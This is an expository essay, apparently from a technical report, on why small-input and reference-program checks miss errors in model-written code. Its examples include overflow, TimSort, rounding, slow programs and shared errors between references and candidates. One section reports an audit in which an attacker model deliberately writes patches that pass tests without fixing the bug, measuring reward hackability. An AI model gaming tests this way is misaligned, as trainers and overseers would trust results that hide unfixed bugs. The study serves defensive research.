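The programs that expose compiler bugs can be tiny. One version of GCC mistranslated a five-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, and the compiled function answered yes. Yang and colleagues present another bug that takes only three lines to trigger. Developers want short examples like these, so testers shrink a failing program before they report it. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012) say in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* that the usual automatic method removes whatever pieces of the program it can, but the result is often still too large or no longer valid C.

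The small-scope hypothesis therefore holds for these compiler bugs, but small random tests are a poor way to find them. The five-line function exposes the bug only because it combines particular types, values and a comparison. A large program contains thousands of expressions, and each is another chance to hit such a combination. If one expression in 100,000 triggers a bug, a program with ten expressions will trigger it 0.01% of the time. A program with 5,000 will trigger it about 5% of the time, and the compiler takes no longer to start.

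The best input size therefore depends on what a larger input adds. A larger C program has more places where something can go wrong, while a larger search tree can make the coincidence needed to reveal a fault rarer. The slow reference can't handle large inputs, so a check against it has to use small ones and can only compensate by running many of them, or all of them.

Even a productive generator eventually stops finding bugs. In 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million Csmith tests on the LLVM compiler overnight and found nothing. A newer generator that writes different kinds of programs still found many bugs in LLVM that Csmith could not. Developers had already fixed the bugs Csmith could trigger, so passing its tests was no longer much evidence about the bugs that remained.

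### From planted faults to the errors models make

Testing with mutants relies on the coupling effect, the observation that tests that reveal simple errors often reveal complicated ones too. Marinov and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that tests that detect many mutants are likely to find real faults, but they did not check this themselves.

Small inputs have also revealed some real mistakes by programmers. The name tree came from a real system for locating network services, and exhaustive testing had found bugs in its original code before the experiment began. Chin and Pearce found errors in Whiley's standard library, including a wrong condition in the specification of a function that sets an item in a list. An array with one item and a recorded length of 0 exposed it. Some real errors therefore have very small counterexamples, but we can't tell what share do, because nobody knows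 how many errors the tests missed.

The best evidence on errors by models comes from *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026), which examined 6,988 AI-written programs for graphics processors. All of them had passed a comparison with a reference on random inputs. These programs turn large arrays of numbers into other large arrays. The paper's tool, Dirigo, picks one position in the output and treats the input values as unknowns. A solver then looks for values that make the program and the reference disagree at that position.

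Dirigo found faults in 600 of the programs. In 374 of them, it found misuse of memory or parallel threads while analysing the code. The other 226 computed wrong results, and 218 of these were wrong at the first output position it checked. Among the other eight, the two rarest faults affected about 0.3% and 0.1% of the output positions. Dirigo needed 32 and 1,289 checks to find them, even though it started with positions where faults are likely. When it checked positions in order instead, it had not found them after 668 and 9,083 checks.

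This supports a claim similar to the small-scope hypothesis, but about a small part of the output instead of a small input. But the figure of 218 out of 226 is probably too favourable, because it counts only the faults that Dirigo found. Dirigo accepted another 3,341 programs, some after checking as few as five positions, and such a check would usually miss a fault that affects one position in a thousand.

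In one fault, which is much like a mutant, a loop that adds up numbers stops one step too early and leaves out half of them. This can make any output position wrong, but only for unusual input values. Random inputs almost never reveal the fault, because they nearly always make the sum well below zero, and the next operation turns all such values into almost the same number. In a simulation of 400,000 output positions, the error never exceeded a twentieth of the test's tolerance.

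In 135 of the 226 programs, the model had left out, added or reordered a whole operation. In 79, it had arranged the data or divided the work wrongly, and in only 12 had it used a wrong function or constant. Marinov and colleagues' tool, which swaps one operator, variable or call for another, would produce few errors of the first two kinds. These proportions are rough, because the collection contains many near-copies and the 135 programs come from only three tasks. Biberstein and colleagues also studied only programs that had passed random tests, so the collection leaves out errors that such tests catch.

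The greedy coin program shows another kind of error, a correct implementation of the wrong method. A model that misunderstands a task or guesses at a shortcut can easily write such a program, but a tool that changes one operator in a correct program is very unlikely to produce one. A kill rate therefore doesn't measure how often errors like this have small counterexamples.

Even if mutants represented a model's errors perfectly, a high kill rate would not guarantee high precision. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for a hard task and 50 are correct. If the check rejects 95% of the wrong ones, about 48 wrong programs pass along with the 50 correct ones, and precision is 51%. If it rejects 99%, precision is 84%.

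## What small inputs miss

Some of the planted faults survived because the size limit on test inputs was one or two elements too low. Other errors appear only on inputs thousands or millions of times larger, far too large for a slow reference to handle. Testing every small input would not catch these errors, because the program is correct on all of them.

### Integer overflow

Binary search finds an item in a sorted array by repeatedly checking the middle item and discarding the half that can't contain the target. To find the middle of the remaining range, programmers usually add the lowest and highest positions and divide by two. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported a bug in this calculation. An ordinary integer in Java can be at most 2^31 − 1. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number, so the computed middle isn't a valid position in the array.

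Suppose the array has 1.5 billion items and the target is the last one. The program checks position 749,999,999 and discards the lower half. It then adds 750,000,000 and 1,499,999,999 and gets −2,044,967,297 instead of 2,249,999,999. It halves that result and crashes when it tries to read the item at position −1,022,483,648.

The overflow error in binary search appears only when the array has roughly 2^30 items (just over a billion) or more. Bloch's Java version was in the standard library for about nine years before the error broke someone's program. Jon Bentley published a version with the same error in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, after proving it correct and testing it. His proof assumed that the line computing the midpoint gives the average of the two bounds, which is false when their sum overflows.

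One repair is to compute low + (high − low)/2, which never exceeds the highest position. The old and new versions give the same answer on every array of up to a billion items, so testing on small inputs can't distinguish them. The repair that Bloch first suggested for C and C++ was also flawed, because the language standard doesn't guarantee what happens when such a sum overflows. A reader pointed this out, and Bloch corrected it in 2008.

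Even a short input can cause overflow. One competition problem that He and colleagues discuss gives up to 200,000 numbers, each at most a billion, and asks for the sum of the products of all pairs, modulo 1,000,000,007. A fast solution squares the total of the numbers, subtracts the total of their squares, and halves the result. Suppose a candidate squares the total before taking any remainder and stores the result in a 64-bit integer, which can hold about 9.22 × 10^18. The square for three numbers of a billion each is 9 × 10^18, which just fits, but a fourth raises it to 1.6 × 10^19, which overflows.

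Four numbers are therefore enough to expose this fault, but only if they are large. If the tester limits the values to 10, even 200,000 of them add up to only two million, and nothing overflows. As with the coins of 1,000 and 1,001, the reference could handle larger values, so the tester only has to raise the limit. Raising it doesn't help with binary search, where the numbers that overflow are positions in the array.

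### A sorting program that fails at 67 million items

Java's standard library sorts arrays of objects with TimSort. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues set out to prove TimSort correct and found that it could crash (*Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, 2017).

TimSort divides the array into runs, which are stretches already in order, and merges them. It keeps a list of the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged, and is meant to keep each waiting run longer than the next two together. Under this rule the lengths grow so quickly that even a very long array can have only a few waiting runs. The programmers therefore reserved a fixed number of places in the list, 40 for the longest arrays.

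After adding a run, the program checks the rule only for the last three runs. Suppose the lengths in the list are 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the runs of 25 and 20. The list is now 120, 80, 45, 30. The last three lengths satisfy the rule, so the program stops, but 120 is less than 80 + 45, which breaks the rule.

These five runs contain 275 items in total, and the program still sorts them correctly. The broken rule only means that more runs can end up waiting than the programmers allowed for. De Gouw and colleagues constructed arrays that make the list as long as possible:

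| Array length | Places needed | Places reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3 | 5 |
| 160 | 5 | 10 |
| 65,536 | 21 | 19, later 24 |
| 131,072 | 23 | 40 |
| 67,108,864 | 41 | 40 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 49 | 40 |

A test that inspected the program's internal state could have found the fault with 275 items. A check that compares only outputs misses it until the list overflows. After the programmers raised the list's capacity from 19 to 24 in response to a bug report, causing an overflow took an array of 67 million items.

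Large random arrays would not have exposed the fault either. The ordered runs in a random array are nearly always very short, and the program extends each to the same minimum length. But the rule breaks only when a new run is longer than one already waiting.

Java's repair also failed. Most projects that used TimSort changed the program so that it maintains the rule, but Java's developers reserved more places, up to 49, relying on a claim in an earlier paper by de Gouw and colleagues about how badly the rule could fail. Auger and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, showed that this claim was false and constructed an input that needs 50 places, which crashed Java's sorting method again. They count three consecutive mistakes about the length of this list.

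The repair that de Gouw and colleagues preferred checks the last four runs instead of three. They used a proof-checking program to show that this version never runs out of places or crashes in any other way. They did not prove that its output is sorted, but comparing it with a simple reference on small arrays tests that well.

### Code that small inputs never reach

TimSort also uses different methods for short and long inputs. If a run is too short, the program uses insertion sort to extend it to a minimum length of at least 16. An array of 15 items or fewer therefore always becomes a single run, and the merging code never has two runs to merge. A check of all 3,628,800 orders of ten items would accept the program even if that code were completely wrong.

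Programmers often write code that switches methods at a certain input size, because simple methods tend to be faster on short inputs. A program can have several such thresholds. TimSort, for example, changes the size of the stack it allocates at 120, 1,542 and 119,151 items. The 95% kill rate that Marinov and colleagues found came from structures with at most seven elements, so it doesn't carry over to code that runs only on inputs of 16 or more.

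Whether a check can test inputs above a threshold depends on how fast the reference is. Even a simple sorting reference that compares all pairs can handle several thousand items, which is enough to pass the thresholds at 16, 120 and 1,542. References that use exhaustive search become too slow at much smaller sizes. Trying every order of 10 items takes 3.6 million attempts, and trying every order of 15 takes 1.3 trillion. Trying every subset of 30 items takes about a billion attempts.

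Suppose a candidate program for such a task uses exhaustive search for up to 30 items and a shortcut for anything larger. On small inputs, the check compares one exhaustive search with another and never tests the shortcut, which is the part more likely to be wrong.

### Rounding errors, recursion and memory

Computers store most fractions only approximately, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. The single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits. A program that counts by adding 1 in this format is exact up to 16,777,216. The next number needs a 25th digit, so the computer rounds it back to 16,777,216, and the count never gets higher. A program that averages 20 million ones this way gets 0.84 instead of 1.

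Usually the error grows more gradually. Each addition of positive numbers can put the total off by up to one part in 17 million. After ten additions the error is below one part in a million, even if every rounding goes in the same direction. An error of one part in a thousand could take as few as about 17,000 additions, but it usually takes many more because some of the errors cancel. A check of such programs has to allow small differences between the two outputs, so on short inputs it accepts a program whose errors become serious on long ones.

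Recursion can fail in a similar way. A recursive function calls itself, and the computer keeps every unfinished call in memory. Python, for example, stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls by default. A recursive program that measures the depth of a tree works on every tree of ten nodes but crashes on a chain of 2,000 nodes in which each node has one child. Large random trees rarely expose this. If each new node attaches to a random earlier one, a tree of 100,000 nodes is only about 30 levels deep.

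A program can also run out of memory on large inputs. A table with one entry for every pair of items has 100 entries for ten items. For 100,000 items it has ten billion entries, which take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes each.

### Correct programs that are too slow

Many programs give the right answer but take too long on large inputs. For the problem about products of pairs, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote a program that multiplies every pair. The program is correct, and a tester could use it as the reference, but 200,000 numbers form 20 billion pairs, so it exceeds the time limit. According to He and colleagues, it passed their short tests and those of TACO, the older collection, because all of these inputs were small. It timed out on large random inputs.

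Large random inputs do not expose some slow programs. Another problem gives a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights. A player can start on any square and move right as long as the next square is not higher, and the task is to find the largest possible number of moves. A program by the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-14B simulates the moves from every starting square. With random heights, the player soon meets a higher square and stops, so the program makes about 1.7 comparisons per start, or 170,000 in total. If the heights decrease all the way, every simulation runs to the end of the row and the program makes five billion comparisons. The program passed the large random tests and failed only on a decreasing row that a generator had produced to trigger this slow case.

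Tests that run most of a program's code can still be far too small to reveal that it is too slow. He and colleagues compared their tests with those of SymPrompt, a method that asks a model for tests covering as many paths through the code as possible. They ran both sets on 163 programs written by GPT-4o, 36 of which were too slow. He and colleagues' tests identified all 36. SymPrompt's tests ran 82% of the lines of code but caused no time-outs. Precision was 95.8% for He and colleagues' tests and 62.3% for SymPrompt's. In one problem that allows trees of up to 100,000 nodes, SymPrompt's largest tree had eight.

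Testing a program's speed can also make correct programs fail. On the same tree problem, He and colleagues' tests rejected a correct program because the time limit was too tight for their computers. Over all 163 programs, the tests' recall was 90.7%, compared with 94.7% for SymPrompt.

### How much precision short tests lose

He et al. also measured how precision changes when a test set contains only short inputs. They had three models write ten programs for each of 1,253 competition problems, and used the official tests or the competition site to determine which programs were correct and fast enough. They also used programs that people had submitted for 800 problems.

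The test sets were built in three steps. GPT-4o first wrote ten short inputs for each problem, none longer than 300 characters. It then wrote a program that generates larger random inputs, and for problems with answers such as "yes" and "no", it wrote a separate generator for each answer. Finally, it listed plausible wrong solutions and wrote generators for inputs on which these would fail or take too long.

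The table gives precision in percent, averaged over four levels of difficulty, with the figure for the hardest problems in brackets.

| Programs by | Short inputs only | With larger inputs | With inputs aimed at likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.4 (8.0) | 64.7 (47.7) | 79.2 (55.9) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.1 (17.1) | 73.2 (59.0) | 81.5 (59.7) |
| GPT-4o | 80.9 (47.3) | 91.2 (76.6) | 93.2 (82.4) |
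| People | 62.7 (42.8) | 76.8 (60.8) | 79.1 (64.2) |

When the tests used only short inputs, 92% of the smallest model's accepted programs for the hardest problems were wrong. The extra tests wrongly failed few programs, lowering that model's average recall only from 92.3% to 91.7%.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of input size, because the short set had ten inputs while the full set averaged 39. Another result suggests that the number of tests matters less than the kind of input. When He and colleagues randomly removed 60% of their tests for 500 problems from the site AtCoder, leaving about 16 per problem, precision fell by only 5.9%. Going from the full set to the ten short inputs on AtCoder problems led to a drop of 30 percentage points for the 7B model's programs and 13 for GPT-4o's. The two comparisons didn't use the same programs and problems, so this is only a rough guide.

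Some of the inputs aimed at likely mistakes are also very small. One problem asks whether a number is the sum of two positive even numbers. A program that answers "yes" for every even number is wrong only for 2. Ten short inputs might not include 2, but checking every small number would catch the error. The last column of the table therefore includes some errors that a better check on small inputs could have found.

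A check on small inputs cannot find a program whose only fault is that it is slow. Of the wrong programs by the three models, 30.0% failed because they ran out of time, compared with 14.9% of the wrong programs by people. He and colleagues think less skilled programmers are more likely to write correct but inefficient programs. The comparison is not exact, because the people solved a different selection of problems. The people's programs were also Python submissions, and Python is a slow language, which would tend to increase their share of time-outs.

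### Why precision depends on the model

In the table, the same ten short inputs have a precision of 42% for one model and 81% for another. As with TACO's tests, much of the difference can come from how often each model is right. Let c be the share of a model's programs that are correct and f the share of its wrong programs that pass. If all correct programs pass, then

precision = c / (c + f(1 − c))

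Suppose that f is 20% and the model writes 1,000 programs. If 100 are correct, they all pass, and so do 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so precision is 36%. If 500 are correct, they all pass, and so do 100 of the 500 wrong ones, so precision is 83%. The tests reject the same share of wrong programs in both cases. With f at 20%, the precision of 42% and 81% in the table would correspond to models that are right 13% and 46% of the time.

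A check that uses a slow reference could realistically accept 20% of wrong programs. He et al. tested one such check on 165 AtCoder problems, with 50 programs for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference and the generators for ten small inputs and one large speed test. The check accepted 17.7% of the wrong programs and rejected 2.2% of the correct ones. At these rates, precision is 38% if a tenth of the programs are correct and 85% if half are. When the model wrote 20 tests directly, including the expected answers, 32.5% of the wrong programs passed.

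The single large input probably makes a big difference. Without it, a check could catch every wrong answer and still accept all the programs that are merely slow. If these are 30% of the wrong programs, precision is at most 27% when a tenth of the programs are correct, or 77% when half are. This limit is rough, because some programs that run out of time may also give wrong answers on small inputs. The large input can also catch programs that crash or run out of memory. It can't catch a program that finishes in time with a wrong answer, such as one caused by an overflow or a rounding error, because the reference is too slow to supply the right answer.

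Precision therefore rises as a model improves, even if the tests stay the same, so higher precision during training doesn't show that the check has become better at rejecting wrong programs. Precision also differs from problem to problem. If a model never solves a problem, every program it writes that passes is a false pass. The models in this experiment are old, and current ones solve far more of these problems, but any model has some problems it can rarely solve.

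### Tasks that accept at least one wrong program

Another way to measure the weakness of tests is to count the training tasks for which at least one wrong program passes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) does this for two collections of software repair tasks, SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym. In each task, a model receives a bug report from a real project and writes a patch, which must pass a set of tests. Each task also includes the developers' own patch, which Rajan used as the reference.

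Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the attacker, received the bug report, the tests and the start of the developers' patch, and tried to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. For each task with passing patches, another model wrote 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran the code on them with the passing patches and with the developers' patch. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' patch.

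Of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 11 (22.4%) were hackable. With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the hackable share averaged 57.8% over three runs. The share was 32.0% when this attacker couldn't see the developers' patch, which is closer to the situation of a model in training. In R2E-Gym, between two and four of 16 tasks were hackable. These samples are small, and the SWE-bench tasks come from only two projects.

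The first version of the audit gave higher figures for Claude Sonnet 4, and other papers still quote them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), for example, cites a range of 25% to 28.5%. Rajan originally counted 14 of the 49 SWE-bench tasks as hackable, but for three of them, the only patches that passed were ones in which the attacker had reproduced the developers' own fix almost exactly.

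Some differences in behaviour are legitimate, because a bug can have more than one valid fix. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the rate to 8.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A hackable task does no harm until a model submits a wrong patch that passes its tests. The coin check with amounts up to 5 is hackable because it accepts the greedy program, but the check's precision would still be 100% if no model ever wrote that program. Rajan therefore also examined patches that had passed their tests and become training data for other models. In the SWE-smith collection, 169 of 873 such patches (19.4%) gave a different answer from the true fix on an input the bug report describes. A model judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong (6.9% of the 873). One of these loads only 400 of the 589 language modules it should. Most of the other 109 differed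 only in harmless ways, such as the order or format of the output.

Two further reviews, also by models, estimated that between 6.4% and 10.5% of patches were wrong. In R2E-Gym's training data, 5.4% of the patches were wrong, compared with 2.3% in a newer collection from NVIDIA.

These figures suggest a precision of roughly 90% to 98%, far higher than the 42% to 81% that short inputs achieved with model-written programs for competition problems. Part of the gap comes from how the two studies identify wrong programs. He and colleagues used official verdicts, which count a slow program as wrong. Rajan used only a few inputs per patch, which reveal only some of the faults and would rarely expose a patch that fails only on very large inputs.

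## When the reference or the comparison is wrong

A small-case reference check counts every disagreement as an error in the candidate. This is a mistake if the reference is wrong, the input is invalid, or both answers are right and differ only in form. If both programs make the same error, the check doesn't detect it.

Coppit, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, ran the check on a tool in use at NASA. They investigated the disagreements by hand, so they could tell what was at fault.

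### Galileo and Nova

The tool, Galileo, estimates how likely a system such as an aircraft is to fail. Its input is a fault tree, which describes how component failures combine to make the whole system fail. Each basic event in the tree is the failure of one component, and gates combine these events. An AND gate fails once all its inputs have failed. A spare gate uses one part at a time and switches to the next when that part fails. A tree can also contain constraints, for example that one component's failure immediately causes another's, or that two components can fail only in a certain order.

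Galileo's main solver turns the tree into a Markov chain, a list of the system's possible states and the rates at which it moves between them. The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the tree, so Galileo uses complicated shortcuts, such as splitting a large tree into independent parts. The reference, Nova, also builds a Markov chain but takes almost no shortcuts. Its programmers translated a formal specification directly into C++, which made Nova slow but easier to verify.

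Coppit and colleagues wanted to test every valid tree of up to six events, counting both basic events and gates. In about a week they tested roughly 250,000 trees, including all trees of up to five events without constraints, and smaller trees with constraints. Nova needed two minutes for a tree of six events, and there are 93 million of those even without constraints, so running them all would have taken 355 years. One of the two difficult trees that had led them to aim for six events has exactly six, so their exhaustive check did not reach it.

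Whenever the programs disagreed, experts calculated the right answer by hand, which was feasible because the trees were small. They found eight faults in Galileo, three in Nova and three in the specification.

One of Galileo's faults involved a spare gate with three parts, where the failure of part 1 also causes part 3 to fail. The gate should then switch to part 2, which still works, but Galileo treated the whole gate as failed and reported too high a probability of failure. Nobody had noticed, because the number looked plausible. One of Nova's faults was a missing check, so it included states in which component 2 failed before component 1 even when a constraint ruled them out.

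Six of the 14 faults were therefore not in the program under test. A training run has no experts to sort out disagreements, so it would have counted every one against Galileo. A single fault can affect thousands of trees, so there could be many wrong verdicts.

### Two solvers that agreed and were both wrong

Galileo has another solver for trees in which the order of failures doesn't matter. It uses binary decision diagrams, a compact way to represent yes-or-no logic, instead of a Markov chain. For these trees, Coppit and colleagues could compare three answers. If Nova agreed with only one of Galileo's solvers, they assumed the other was wrong.

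On one group of trees, Nova and the Markov solver agreed, but the decision-diagram solver gave a different answer. The experts worked through the decision-diagram method by hand and got the same answer as that solver. The researchers then suspected that Nova and the Markov solver shared a bug, but a hand calculation with the Markov method matched the answer from those two tools. The results were puzzling because everyone understood from the literature that the two methods were equivalent.

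After a weekend of research, an expert found the explanation in the journal article that had established the equivalence. The equivalence holds only if component failures are sufficiently unlikely, a condition the specification had left out. In the tree that revealed the problem, one component's failure rate, 0.01, was too high. All three programs gave an answer for this tree when they should have given none.

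A check that compared only Nova and the Markov solver would have passed these trees. Both programs had the same gap in their specification and used the same method, so they made the same error. The decision-diagram solver also had the gap, but it used a different method and produced a different number.

### Separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Agreement between two programs is strong evidence only if they rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs meet this condition. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority answer. Its supporters also recommended testing programs by running two versions on many inputs and accepting the outputs wherever they agree.

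Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

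Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs if failures were independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs. A program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them, although it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. If the Irvine program were the reference for the Virginia one, the reference would be wrong whenever the candidate was, and the check would detect the error only if their wrong answers differed. On another 613 inputs, the Irvine program failed and the Virginia program was right, so the check would count the reference's errors as the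 candidate's.

About half of the 45 faults in the programs affected more than one version. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at the second point is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because the students had simply overlooked the same case. They suggest instead that some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone. Another possibility is that compilers and tests catch the more random mistakes, so the ones that remain are more often shared.

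These programs were short and written for a single problem, so the results may not carry over to other problems. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a partial replication by Les Hatton on a different task, which also found that programs did not fail independently. Hatton later argued that using several versions can still improve reliability.

Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. Using a different model to write the reference therefore helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent, especially if both models are accurate. Multiple-choice questions offer few ways to be wrong, though, so the result is only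 indirect evidence about code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that earlier studies of model-written programs measured correctness, diversity and quality, but not whether the programs fail on the same inputs.

### When one model writes both programs

A reference that searches through every possible solution is unlikely to share an error in the candidate's algorithm. In the coin task, for example, the reference never takes the greedy shortcut. But both programs depend on the same understanding of the problem.

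Suppose the coin problem allows only one coin of each value, but because of a misreading, both the reference and the fast candidate allow any number of each. With coins 1, 3 and 4, the amount 6 is impossible to pay, yet both programs return 2, for 3 + 3. They agree on all 48 small inputs, and larger inputs or more tests would not reveal the error because both programs correctly solve the version with unlimited coins.

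The harm from misreadings depends on whether they affect both the reference and the candidate for the same problem. Suppose a model writes a reference and a candidate for each of 1,000 problems. Each time it writes a program, it has a 5% chance of misreading the problem. All misreadings of a given problem are the same, and the programs have no other errors.

- If the misreadings are independent, the candidate is wrong on 50 problems and the reference shares the error on two or three of them. The check rejects the other 47 or so wrong candidates. It also rejects about 47 correct ones, because the reference misread those problems. Precision is 99.7% and recall is 95%.
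- If certain problem statements mislead the model every time, both programs are wrong on the same 50 problems. The check accepts all 1,000 candidates, with a precision of 95% and a recall of 100%.

An independent error in the reference therefore tends to cause false fails, while a shared error causes false passes. Shared errors are also harder to spot. The second case produces no disagreements, even though about 20 times as many wrong programs pass.

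The sample inputs and outputs that usually come with a competition problem offer some protection against misreading it. In *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the reference, which must reproduce all the sample outputs before the system uses it. The problem's author wrote those outputs, so they don't depend on how the model read the text. But they reveal a misreading only if it changes one of the sample answers. With coins 1, 3 and 4, the fewest coins that make 7 is two, whether or not coins can repeat. If a model wrote both the problem and the samples, the samples may contain the same misunderstanding as the reference.

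### How reliable model-written answers are

A tester without a reference program could ask a model to state the expected output for each input. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, measured how often such outputs are right. Two small models wrote up to three tests per programming problem, each with an input and an expected output. The researchers ran the inputs on programs that the competition site had accepted, and considered only inputs on which all of these programs agreed.

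| Problems | Model | Stated outputs that match (%) | Sets with every test confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 used during development | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.2 | 4.8 |
| 142 used during development | Qwen3.5-9B | 58.9 | 11.5 |
| 114 from another source | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 27.8 | 2.5 |
| 114 from another source | Qwen3.5-9B | 50.1 | 5.1 |

The last column matters most for an all-or-nothing reward, because a single wrong expected output causes every correct program to be rejected. Liang and colleagues conclude that even the better model makes too many errors to serve as an oracle for rewards. The models had to answer without a long chain of reasoning, and larger models would do better.

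When a model writes a brute-force program instead, the expected answers come from running that program. In the AtCoder experiment by He and colleagues, a check with such references rejected only 2.2% of the correct programs. A reference that is wrong on any of its ten test inputs normally causes every correct program for that problem to fail. If all problems had equally many correct programs, wrong references could have affected at most three or four of the 165 problems. The share could be higher among hard problems, because they have fewer correct programs and so count for less in the 2.2% figure.

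One example is the card game whose reference can only handle short rows. The model could not solve it efficiently, but its brute-force program got every test output right.

The same experiment included tests for which the model stated the outputs directly. These rejected only 2.6% of the correct programs, but they had already been filtered, so the low rate doesn't show that direct outputs are nearly as reliable. Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote a solution to each problem, and the researchers removed every test that this solution failed. They also dropped any problem with fewer than five tests left. This filter removes many wrong outputs, but if the solution is wrong, it also removes the tests that would have exposed the mistake.

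The larger difference was in false passes, which were almost twice as common with the direct tests. Much of this probably comes from the inputs. One problem allows up to 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes, but no direct test had more than five of either. He and colleagues suggest that the model kept to cases simple enough that it could be confident of the answer. The reference check also had its large speed test. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites an earlier study's finding that testers need to measure the correctness and strength of model-written oracles separately. Here the direct tests were about as correct as the reference check's tests but much weaker.

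Brute-force references have not always been this good. In the *ALGO* experiments of 2023, 28% of ChatGPT's straightforward programs for CodeContests problems were wrong. Human-written programs can also be unreliable. He and colleagues collected supposedly correct solutions to 32,500 problems, and for 6.6% of the problems, all of these solutions were wrong. For the rest, they ran up to eight solutions per problem and kept the outputs only if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. This removes isolated errors, but if two programs share a fault, their wrong output can still be chosen over a correct program's output.

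Even a low error rate per test can make an all-or-nothing reward fail many correct programs. In *X-Coder* (2026), a project that trains models on synthetic programming tasks, 5.27% of the expected outputs were wrong. If such errors fell at random and each problem had 20 tests, 66% of the problems would have at least one wrong expected output, and every correct program for those problems would fail. The true share is probably lower, because a wrong reference can spoil many tests for the same problem, which concentrates the errors in fewer problems.

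*X-Coder* rewards the share of tests passed, so one wrong expected output lowers a correct program's score only slightly. GRPO also compares programs run on the same tests, so an error that lowers all their scores equally cancels out. But it doesn't if a faulty program's output matches the wrong expected output, because that program then passes a test that correct programs fail.

### Invalid inputs

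A problem statement specifies which inputs are valid, and a correct program may do anything on the others. Suppose a coin problem allows only amounts that can be paid exactly, but a test uses coins of 3 and 4 and an amount of 5. The reference might return 0 while a correct candidate crashes. Counting that crash as an error is a false fail.

He et al. tested 53 programs with AFL++, a widely used tool that feeds programs random and unexpected inputs. Its tests accepted only 30% of the correct programs, while the researchers' own tests accepted 87%. They attribute the low figure to the large number of invalid inputs.

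Invalid inputs can also make tests look better than they are. Liang and colleagues scored test sets by the share of known wrong programs they rejected, using a single accepted program as the reference. Small automatic changes to the inputs seemed to raise this share by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points. The researchers then ran the tests on other accepted programs and removed any test on which one of them crashed or disagreed. With those tests removed, the change in the share was between −1.5 and 2.2 points. The removed tests had accounted for 9.5 to 14.9 points of the apparent gain, depending on the model and the problems.

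Two doctoral students reviewed a sample of 300 disputed inputs without knowing how any program had behaved on them. From their judgements, Liang and colleagues estimate that 94.4% of all disputed inputs were invalid. Most of the changed inputs broke the problem's rules, and the wrong programs failed for reasons unrelated to their faults.

Adding one more accepted program removed most of the false gain, leaving an apparent improvement of 3.6 to 4.3 points. A tester with two references can use the same method and drop any input on which the two disagree. This also removes some valid inputs. The students both judged an estimated 3.6% of the disputed inputs to be valid. The figure was 27.9% for disputed inputs in the test sets built by asking the model for more inputs instead of changing existing ones, though it comes from only 50 cases. Valid inputs on which accepted programs disagree are likely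 to be difficult, so dropping them can let wrong programs pass.

In *HARDTESTGEN*, a model writes the validator that rejects invalid inputs. He and colleagues let the model leave out a rule that would take too long to check, in which case only the generator ensures that inputs follow it. They ended up with no valid inputs for 3.7% of the problems.

A validator or generator that is too strict causes false passes because it leaves out inputs that could expose a fault. For example, an early version of the generator used to test Galileo never produced spare gates with only one input, or trees in which two spare gates share a part. Coppit and colleagues consider both cases important to test, but a check that seemed exhaustive would have missed them.

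They found that they could easily detect such errors by comparing the number of generated trees with the number they expected. The same test works for the coin task, where eight coin sets and six amounts should give 48 inputs. If a bug prevents the generator from ever putting 3 and 4 in the same set, it produces 36 inputs instead of 48, and the greedy program passes them all because its only failure requires exactly those two coins.

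### Problems with several right answers

Comparing the two outputs directly is not enough for a quarter of the problems He and colleagues collected. One problem is to find two different numbers in a given range such that one divides the other. For the range 1 to 10, "2 and 4" and "3 and 9" are both right, as are many other pairs. A check that compares the candidate's pair with the reference's rejects nearly every correct program. A comparison function can instead check whether the candidate's pair meets the conditions, which doesn't require the reference's answer.

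Other problems need both. In one, the program must give each undirected edge in a graph a direction so that the graph has no cycles, or answer "NO" if this is impossible. The reference shows whether a solution exists, and the comparison function then has to check that the candidate's graph has no cycles and contains all the original edges. Without the test for missing edges, a program could answer "YES" with an empty graph and pass.

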